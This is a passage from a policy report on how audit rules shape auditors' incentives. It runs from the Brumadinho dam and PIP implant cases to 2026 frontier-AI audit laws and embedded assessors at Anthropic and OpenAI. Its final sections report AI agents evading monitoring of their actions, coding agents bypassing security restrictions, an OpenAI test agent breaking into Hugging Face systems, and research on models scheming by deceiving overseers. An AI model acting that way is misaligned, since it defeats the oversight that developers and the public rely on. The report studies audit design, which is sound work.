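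PIP went bankrupt, and in 2013 a French court sentenced its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud. Many of the women sued the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not comply. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected one patient's claim that year, but in 2020 it accepted that certifiers could in principle be liable to patients and sent another case back for a new hearing. In France, an appeal court cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, the highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found the company negligent in 2021.

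Losing its certificate would have ended PIP's European sales, a sanction about as drastic as closing a mine. Nothing suggests that this threat influenced TÜV Rheinland, which had no finding to suppress, but it gave PIP a strong reason to hide what it was doing, as in the models of evasive clients. The 2017 ruling creates another problem, because a certifier that looks at less sees fewer warning signs and so less often has a duty to investigate. European law now requires surprise audits of such manufacturers at least once every five years, along with product tests.

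### How much the threat of closure explains

A safety factor is a matter of degree, but the Brazilian declaration allowed only two answers. Because Namba expected a negative answer to stop the mine, deciding whether 1.09 was enough also meant deciding whether to shut down the client. TÜV SÜD put its reservations in 17 safety recommendations instead. It says that Vale failed to carry out many of them and that enforcing them was the authorities' job. A conditional certificate could have made the recommendations binding and given the engineers a way to report a weak dam without closing the mine.

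Closure was also a poor match for the danger. TÜV SÜD argues that a negative declaration would have led to extra safety measures and a ban on operating the dam, but not to the evacuation of people living downstream. The claimants say it would have led to warnings and evacuations. If TÜV SÜD is right, the rule threatened the mine's production without directly moving anyone out of the mud's path. *CPI conclui que Vale sabia dos riscos e aponta responsáveis* (Por Dentro de Minas, 2019) reports that the state assembly's inquiry criticised Vale for keeping its own staff in offices below the dam.

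Fear of losing business also explains part of the decision, and it would have existed under a milder rule. Vale could replace an auditor over a costly repair as well as over a closure. But a closure costs the client more, so this fear is hard to separate from the pressure created by the harsher rule.

If the engineers had expected TÜV SÜD to pay a €600 million sanction after a collapse, signing to keep a Vale contract worth €1 million in profit would have made financial sense only if they put the chance of that sanction below one in 600. They may have thought a collapse was that unlikely. They may also have assumed that the German parent would never have to pay, and it is still contesting the sanction nearly eight years later. The loss of contracts discussed in the e-mails could have come within months.

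Auditors' refusals after the collapse suggest that their own risk mattered a great deal. Within weeks, 17 of Vale's dams and dikes in Brazil failed to get declarations of stability, and Vale said it would resume production at those sites only once it had assured their safety, according to Mining Journal's *Brazil reportedly preparing charges Vale*. Auditors were now refusing to sign even though refusal still stopped production. By then police had arrested Namba and other engineers. Vale also had less reason to press for signatures, and some engineers had probably changed their methods, so fear of prison cannot fully explain the refusals. Still, they are hard to explain if the threat of closure alone was enough to silence auditors.

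The loose standard made signing easier. With a fixed minimum safety factor of 1.3, an engineer would have had to falsify the calculation to produce a positive declaration, and a second engineer could have checked it. Because TÜV SÜD could argue that 1.09 was sufficient, the dispute is about professional judgement, and the Munich court has appointed an expert to assess it. A fixed minimum would not have removed the pressure, which could have shifted to the assumptions behind the calculation, but it would have made giving in riskier. Closure, fees and the loose standard probably worked together at Brumadinho, and one case cannot show how much each contributed.

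### Failures that get investigated

Inquiries mostly follow disasters, so they overstate how often a clean certificate conceals something. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 certified dams, auditors passed 100 under pressure from the client. If 2% of those collapsed, compared with 0.1% of the rest, there would be two collapses among the 100 and about one among the other 900. Investigators would find pressure in roughly two-thirds of the collapses, although it affected only a tenth of the certificates. They would also learn nothing about the 98 dams that auditors passed under pressure and that did not collapse.

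The record is also incomplete for the failures it does cover. On his lawyer's advice, Namba declined to answer questions at a Senate hearing in April 2019 (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2019). CGU drew partly on the findings of a committee that Vale had appointed, and Vale had an interest in sharing the blame with its auditor. Prosecutors and claimants choose which e-mails to quote, and people who know that a dam collapsed will read an engineer's passing doubt as a warning.

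Honest refusals leave fewer records, because a dam that its owner repairs after a bad report attracts no inquiry. The investigators' files on Brumadinho include one refusal, by a drilling contractor rather than a certifier. In September 2018 Alphageos turned down drilling work on the dam because the plan lacked the equipment it thought necessary for that depth, and told Namba so in an e-mail citing international recommendations. Fugro then accepted the job, according to Brasil de Fato, and the work went ahead. Alphageos gave up only one job, so its refusal does not show how a certifier behaves when refusing would close a mine.

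The mining agency's database could help fill some of these gaps because it includes declarations for dams that never collapsed. Researchers could recalculate the safety factors for a random sample of dams and compare them with the auditors' declarations. If doubtful dams received positive declarations more often where a refusal would have stopped a large mine, that would be much better evidence of how the threat of closure affects auditors than the e-mails from one disaster.

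## What laws and bills say about auditing frontier AI developers

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Two months later California passed laws on who may carry out such audits. Members of Congress have proposed a stricter national scheme. The first Illinois audits are not due until 2028, so for now the wording of these rules is the best guide to what an auditor would gain or lose by reporting a violation.

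The laws call a company a *frontier developer* if it trains a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most duties fall on large frontier developers, which in California, New York and Illinois are those with annual revenue above $500 million (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The laws address catastrophic risks, which in Illinois means foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model might do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

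### Safety rules that companies write for themselves

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025 (SB 53), which set the pattern for later laws, requires large developers to publish a *frontier AI framework* explaining how they test their models for catastrophic risk and what safeguards they apply. The state can penalise developers that don't follow their own frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, says this approach trusts companies to design their own risk management while government bodies check their claims. It adds that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

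California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and $3 million for later ones. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the California, New York and Illinois laws have nearly identical definitions and enforcement, but only Illinois makes developers hire an auditor. In the other two states, officials must rely on the company's disclosures, its employees or their own inquiries.

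### Illinois sends the report through the developer

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires each large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must have relevant technical expertise but does not need a state licence. The act does not limit how long an auditor may serve or stop a developer from replacing one after a bad report.

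The compulsory audit covers only the section of the act that requires the developer to follow its framework, publish safety information about new models and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report safety incidents is in a different section, so an auditor could meet the act's requirements without checking whether the developer had concealed an incident.

The auditor has a right to all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read these materials on company premises and keep them confidential, and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect valuable secrets, but they also leave the auditor with less evidence if the two later disagree about what the auditor saw.

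The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any "material deviations", and assess the company's internal controls. The lead auditor must sign it. The act does not define "substantially" or "material", so an auditor can soften a finding without stating anything false.

The report goes to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It can redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it must describe and justify what it removes.

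Even if officials ask for the report, the act entitles them only to the redacted version. The act does exempt unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from public-records requests if the state obtains them, so its drafters evidently thought that officials might get them some other way. The developer must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward, and a court could presumably order the developer to hand it over.

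The attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. Punishable violations include skipping the audit, failing to publish a required document, making a misleading statement and failing to comply with the company's own framework. An auditor's main finding is whether the company followed its framework, so a report that it didn't also describes a punishable violation.

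The penalties are small relative to the companies' revenue. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company the audit rule covers, and $3 million is 0.015% of revenue for one that earns $20 billion a year. Private citizens cannot sue under the act, and it does not let the state suspend a model because of an audit finding.

The act contains no penalty for the auditor. An auditor that signs a false report could still face a lawsuit under contract or fraud law, because the act leaves other legal duties in place. Unlike the accountants who must report some illegal acts to the SEC, the auditor has no duty to tell the state anything if the developer fails to act on its findings.

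### Does whistleblower protection reach the auditor's staff?

The Illinois act protects "covered employees", which it defines as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for telling the authorities about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent them from doing so.

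The definition does not specify whose employee the person must be, so a lawyer could argue that it includes someone who assesses those risks for an audit firm. But the rest of the section seems to be about the developer's own staff. It requires the developer to post notices in its workplaces, inform new employees of their rights and run an anonymous internal reporting channel, and it does not mention auditors or contractors.

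Even on the broader reading, the protection would be incomplete. It restrains only the developer, so an audit firm could dismiss an employee who had upset an important client. The act also lets the developer impose confidentiality on the auditor, with no exception for sending an unredacted finding to the attorney general. An auditor, like any member of the public, can report a critical safety incident to the state, but a company can break its own framework without having such an incident.

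### California regulates auditors but not the need for an audit

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, both summarised by Mondaq (2026). From 2029, AB 1405 prohibits auditors from offering or conducting audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with California law unless they have registered with the state. Auditors may not review their own work or assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous year, was materially responsible for its subject at the client. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

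If the state confirms that an auditor broke these rules, it can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Removal is a real sanction because an unregistered auditor loses the whole California market for such work. Its strength depends on how likely the state is to notice a bad audit.

SB 813 creates a second, voluntary tier of auditors called *independent verification organizations* (IVOs). An auditor becomes an IVO by showing the state that it has expertise in assessing AI risks, and the state can suspend or end that status. IVOs must report every year on their methods, governance and funding.

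Neither law requires developers to commission an audit, and the incentive to do so comes from the courts. If someone sues a company over harm from an AI model, an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, the meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. A developer that commissions an audit for this benefit wants evidence for its defence, so it has little reason to hire an auditor who produces evidence for the plaintiff.

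On 18 September, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which moved the laws' deadlines forward. The state must publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and open the registry that year. Newsom also gave the responsible agency until 16 November 2026 to send him recommendations, developed with national experts, on stronger measures. These include placing IVOs inside frontier developers' offices, having them verify companies' frameworks and risk assessments, and creating a government-verifiable "kill switch" for frontier models. He asked the experts to consider whether these measures are feasible and would work. Developers would have no duty to accept resident auditors unless the state adopted new rules.

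### Two kinds of audit in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create two kinds of audit. The first is an annual compliance audit for large developers that closely follows the Illinois version. The developer hires and pays the auditor, cannot tie the fee to the result, and sends officials a redacted report within 30 days. One difference is that the government would probably get the full report. The audit provisions mention only a redacted copy, but a general rule elsewhere in the bill requires developers to send the government an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions.

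The bill defines large developers mainly by spending. It covers companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years and earned more than $50 million, so it could apply to a well-funded start-up that the Illinois law doesn't cover. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts separately. A company that ignored its own framework for 90 days could owe up to $90 million, while the same conduct might cost it $1 million in Illinois.

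The second kind of audit applies to very large developers, which have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Each would have to retain an IVO licensed by a new federal official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This duty would begin a year after the first IVO with spare capacity gets a licence, so it would not take effect if no suitable organization applied.

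The IVO's task is broader than a compliance audit because it judges whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, regardless of what the developer committed to in its framework. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard has no fixed number, so two competent assessors could disagree about the same model, much as engineers could disagree about whether a safety factor of 1.09 was enough at Brumadinho.

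An IVO must report at least every six months, and the report goes to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer |
| By day 14 | The developer tells the IVO what it will do about the recommendations |
| Within 7 days of that reply | The IVO gives its opinion on whether the response is adequate |
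| By day 30 | The developer sends the government a summary and the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted report |

This prevents the client from delaying or editing the formal report. But the bill does not mention drafts, so a developer could still read one and argue with the IVO before day 0. The IVO must also disclose any material limits on its access, and its lead partner must certify that the report omits nothing material.

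If new information invalidates an earlier favourable conclusion, the IVO must submit another report within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate findings. This would work as a backcheck, although the bill does not require a different IVO to perform it.

### From a finding to a suspension order

An IVO's finding that safeguards are inadequate would not by itself lead to a penalty. The bill fines very large developers for failing to retain an IVO, denying it access, missing the deadlines or misrepresenting their response, but not for rejecting the IVO's recommendations. A developer could honestly reply that it planned to do nothing, and the IVO could record that this was inadequate, without either breaking the verification rules.

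If the IVO concludes that inadequate safeguards pose an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then order the developer to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The jump from no penalty to a possible suspension resembles an all-or-nothing sanction, at least when the auditor is deciding what to write.

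Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes the IVO model, welcomed the bill but asked for more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. The bill might already allow for some, because it requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". But these appear among the rules on licensing IVOs, so they may not bind developers.

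The meaning of "imminent" matters to an IVO deciding whether to make a referral. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Because a catastrophic risk is itself a foreseeable and material risk of disaster, a present risk, read literally, could be any such danger that exists today, even if the disaster is unlikely to happen soon. A narrower reading would require the disaster to be close. The 72-hour deadline starts only when the IVO makes its determination, so an IVO that is still studying the question has not missed it.

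A referral does not automatically stop a model. The Secretary can first issue a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the risk is too urgent for that, the developer gets its chance promptly afterwards. It then has ten days to request a hearing, where the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.

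The Secretary could also issue a partial order that restricts one use of a model or allows the model to operate with specified safeguards. Each order would have to state the conditions for ending it. A developer that disobeyed would face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, so a single violation lasting through a 45-day order could bring a penalty of up to $450 million. Anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

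### What an IVO could lose

The bill forbids an IVO from knowingly making a material misrepresentation or omission in a report. It sets no fine for IVOs that break this rule, because its civil penalties for verification failures apply only to developers. A separate federal law against lying to government agencies could still apply to a deliberate falsehood.

The main sanction for auditors is the loss of their licence. The Under Secretary must write rules that require revocation if an IVO misled officials about its methods, lost its independence, used obsolete methods or failed to meet its obligations, including the ban on misrepresentation. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, even if no accident had happened.

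In that last case, an IVO could keep its licence by proving that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to carry it out. This gives an IVO a direct reason to report a weakness clearly and early, and none of the other American rules offers auditors anything similar. The defence is less useful to an IVO that missed the weakness, even if it had worked carefully.

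Revocation is a severe penalty, and the bill includes no milder one, though the rules could add one. If there were only a few IVOs, closing one could also leave developers with nobody to assess them. Prosecutors faced the same difficulty with the largest accounting firms. Under the bill, the GAO would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence from the AI industry.

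### Immunity, and what it leaves out

A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed, except for deaths and serious physical injuries that its wilful misconduct caused. Victims would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and could not demand the IVO's documents until the court had considered a motion to dismiss. An IVO that followed its legal obligations could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

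The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a 2005 law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Under that definition, the person must act intentionally for a wrongful purpose, know that they have no legal or factual justification, and disregard an obvious risk so great that the harm is highly likely to outweigh the benefit. An IVO that accepted a developer's reassurances too easily would be careless but would not come close to meeting this test.

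The exception covers only death and serious physical injury, not financial loss. If a model caused a cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property and injured nobody, the owners could not sue the IVO even if it had deliberately hidden the danger. This is nearly the opposite of gatekeeper liability, under which auditors can be held liable for failing to prevent or report a client's wrongdoing.

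The immunity also seems to leave IVOs exposed to lawsuits from their clients, because it covers losses from a catastrophe that actually happens. Suppose an IVO refers a model to the Secretary, the government suspends the model for 45 days, and the alarm proves false. Under the bill's wording, the developer could try to sue the IVO for its losses from the suspension. US law protects accountants from such lawsuits when they report illegal acts to the SEC.

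The bill does not protect an IVO's staff from retaliation or stop a developer from switching to another licensed IVO after a critical report. Federal conflict-of-interest rules might limit switching, since IVOs would have to disclose their funding sources. The sponsors' June draft included whistleblower protections for employees, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), but the bill they introduced in July does not.

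The annual compliance auditors need no licence and get no immunity, and the ban on misrepresentation does not mention them.

### Europe can fine a share of turnover

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to models that pose *systemic risk*, which the act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but the act does not require them to hire an outside auditor.

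The main commitments to outside evaluation are in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their frontier models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for evaluators and found none. The developer appoints the evaluators and sends any available reports from them to the European Commission's AI Office. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against outside researchers who test released models and publish what they find, if the researchers follow conditions such as responsible disclosure.

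The Commission can also evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts, who would not depend on the developer for future business. It can require a company to fix a problem, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw the model from the market.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for developers with a turnover above €500 million, roughly the size at which Illinois begins to require audits. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million, a hundred times the top Illinois penalty for a single violation. When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the commitments the developer made under the code.

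| Rule | Who hires the auditor? | Who receives the report? | Client sanction | Auditor sanction | Auditor protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer, which sends the state a redacted copy | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | None in the act | Fee cannot depend on the result |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Developer | Developer, which forwards it to federal officials | Up to $1 million per violation per day | None in the bill | Fee cannot depend on the result |
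| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Very large developer, from licensed IVOs | Government and developer at the same time | Fines for obstructing the process, possible suspension, up to $10 million a day for defying an order | Loss of licence | Immunity from most suits over catastrophes, and a licence defence for weaknesses it reported |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer | None for skipping the audit | Removal from the registry or loss of IVO status | Independence rules, but no right to be hired again |
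| EU AI Act and code | Developer under the code, or the Commission | Developer, which passes it on, or the Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, and market restrictions | None for outside evaluators | Promise not to retaliate under the code |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are not in the table because neither requires an audit.

### The unfinished federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors from both parties. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees and lists no further progress. In August, co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a September committee vote and new language on containing models during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). An AI agent that OpenAI was testing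 had recently broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The bill as introduced would stop states from enforcing their own rules on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as targets of that clause. If the July text had passed, it could have cancelled the Illinois audits before the first one took place.

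The sponsors have since changed their approach. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, but she had not published the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The White House, by contrast, directed the Justice Department in a December 2025 executive order to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

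Two other bills would give the government powers that don't rely on a paid auditor. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after a developer reported an incident. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's figure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release. Its sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, said outside testers could help developers but lacked the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

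None of these bills is likely to become law in its present form before the current Congress ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes support in both parties for safety rules on frontier models, but calls their scope and timing uncertain while a Republican holds the White House. Ted Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure.

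Illinois's act lets the state accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own, but only if the federal rules are at least substantially equivalent and also require independent audits.

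## How AI companies' outside assessors work today

The audits Illinois requires do not begin until 2028. Outside assessors work at frontier developers today because the companies invited them, or because the companies signed the EU's code and so promised to have their models tested. Most belong to small nonprofits. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI and DeepMind employee, founded it in 2022.

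Until recently, assessors mostly tested models from outside the company. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4, and it told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had helped to check its models for key risks. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) wrote that assessors often get little time and limited access and information, which can make their work less rigorous. At the end of 2025, most assessors had only the access that any customer had, according to Brundage and colleagues.

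In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace of AI development and promised to bring independent assessors inside his company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the same promise. Later that month President Trump presented a voluntary accord that encouraged AI companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak because its assessors may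 also work for other companies. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company says it will generally try to share these details when an assessment really needs them.

METR can publish its conclusions about risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly that a redaction goes too far, as long as it does not reveal the redacted text.

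METR refuses money from AI companies, so a critical report cannot cost it a fee, but the companies do give it large amounts of free model use for testing (Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*). METR could still lose its desks and its access. Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. A bank cannot remove its examiners, but no law requires Anthropic to keep METR, so only their contract and the likely bad publicity deter Anthropic from ending the arrangement.

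Anthropic's other assessors have weaker rights than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers of access the company is setting up. Assessors in the first tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after that review, so it would make that decision after reading SecureBio's findings.

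### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, described in its post *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collected the terms that OpenAI and the assessors have made public:

| Assessor | What it examines | Access and length | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, with confidential details redacted |
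| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results | Model versions, test results and monitoring records from that run | Its own conclusions, with confidential details redacted |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with a follow-up of about eight weeks planned for early 2027 | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
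| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Researchers placed inside OpenAI | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Under Apollo's terms, which are the most detailed, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

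Apollo can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours but lets it withhold the easiest proof of a damaging claim. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out, and can withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property.

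METR will set its own priorities, but only within one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. Thezvi noted that none of the four assessments will cover whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the main question in an Illinois audit.

Employees may also have become warier of assessors and tell them less. In October OpenAI dismissed three members of staff for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. The dismissals could make employees more guarded even if OpenAI's account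 is correct.

### Unwelcome findings

Assessors have published findings that reflect badly on the companies they assess. In December 2024 Apollo reported that several leading models, when strongly nudged towards a goal, could scheme, meaning that they could pursue the goal by deceiving the people in charge of them (Apollo Research's *Scheming research*). In March 2026 METR described several new weaknesses that one of its staff had found in three weeks of attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents.

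METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. They found one way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored and another for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security restrictions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the two groups had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and this time the groups could not independently disclose what it had redacted. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness affecting its working safeguards, but that the assessors have not checked the fixes.

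Time was the tightest limit on the inquiry into the July attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents eventually took part. OpenAI first offered the three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, two days on site, and later visits brought the total to six. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the output of these analysis agents was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The company decides how much time an auditor gets, and an auditor short of time can miss a violation without concealing anything.

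Anthropic, too, has limited what METR can show its readers. For a pilot review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2025) asked the company to complete a checklist confirming assumptions that METR's assessment depended on, but could not publish the answers. Readers had to trust both METR's judgement and Anthropic's private statements.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows one way to limit the damage from such secrecy. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR wrote private reports first, and the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose. But METR also declared that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions, so it could not hide an important redaction without making a false statement.

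Another useful practice is to publish the draft. When Anthropic planned changes to its February 2026 risk report during a review, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. Readers can compare the two to judge whether METR's opinion changed because the company's evidence improved or because METR softened its tone. Public audit reports seldom allow that comparison.

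These examples show that assessors do publish bad news, but not how often they report the problems they find. OpenAI has both the 61-page report and the public summary, so it could compare them for that one case, but it has the least reason of any party to publish the result.

### Few assessors and few clients

Only a handful of groups do this work at the largest developers. METR has struggled to hire enough researchers, even though it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a months-long audit of moderate depth costs $1 million or more, so METR's commitments could pay for up to about 70 of them. METR also spends money on research, but for now people who can do the work seem scarcer than funding.

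A company that dropped METR after a critical report would find few replacements with the same standing, which gives METR some power in negotiations. NDTV reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what assessors could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. But METR also has few companies to study. The four in its *Frontier Risk Report* include the makers of several of the strongest models, so losing access to one would remove much of what METR exists to examine. METR is a nonprofit that takes no fees, so a critical report puts its access at risk rather than its income.

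AI companies also have a reason to tell assessors less when they share them with rivals, because they worry that an assessor's staff could carry secrets to a competitor. Attackers stole a METR key to public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The METR team assigned to Anthropic therefore works apart from its colleagues, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the team learns.

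People who understand frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them, as Barnes did, and many hold shares in those companies. Anthropic's stated criteria for assessors exclude shareholdings in the company and financial dependence on it. Donors can also have a stake. In September a Substack writer alleged that money behind METR traces back to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose foundation holds Anthropic shares. Protos reported the allegation without verifying it. Moskovitz says the shares bring him no personal benefit, and the head of Coefficient Giving, a funder named in the allegation, says the shares did not go to his organisation. If the money does follow that route, it should be disclosed, but it would be a weaker influence than a client's fee because the company could not cut it off after a bad report.

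Commercial assessors might also be tempted to go easy on a client that could buy them. Goodfire sells a platform for studying the internal workings of AI models. OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire is said to have turned OpenAI down. An assessor hoping for such an offer would risk far more than an audit fee by annoying its client, and rules that cover only fees and shares would not address this incentive.

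### Proposed rules for independence

The most detailed proposals come from Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce. They would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit and require everyone else on the audit to disclose theirs. Staff moving between auditors and AI companies, in either direction, would face a cooling-off period. Because there are few experts, a recent employee could still work on a narrow technical part of an audit under someone else's lead. Audit firms would also have to keep consulting separate from auditing.

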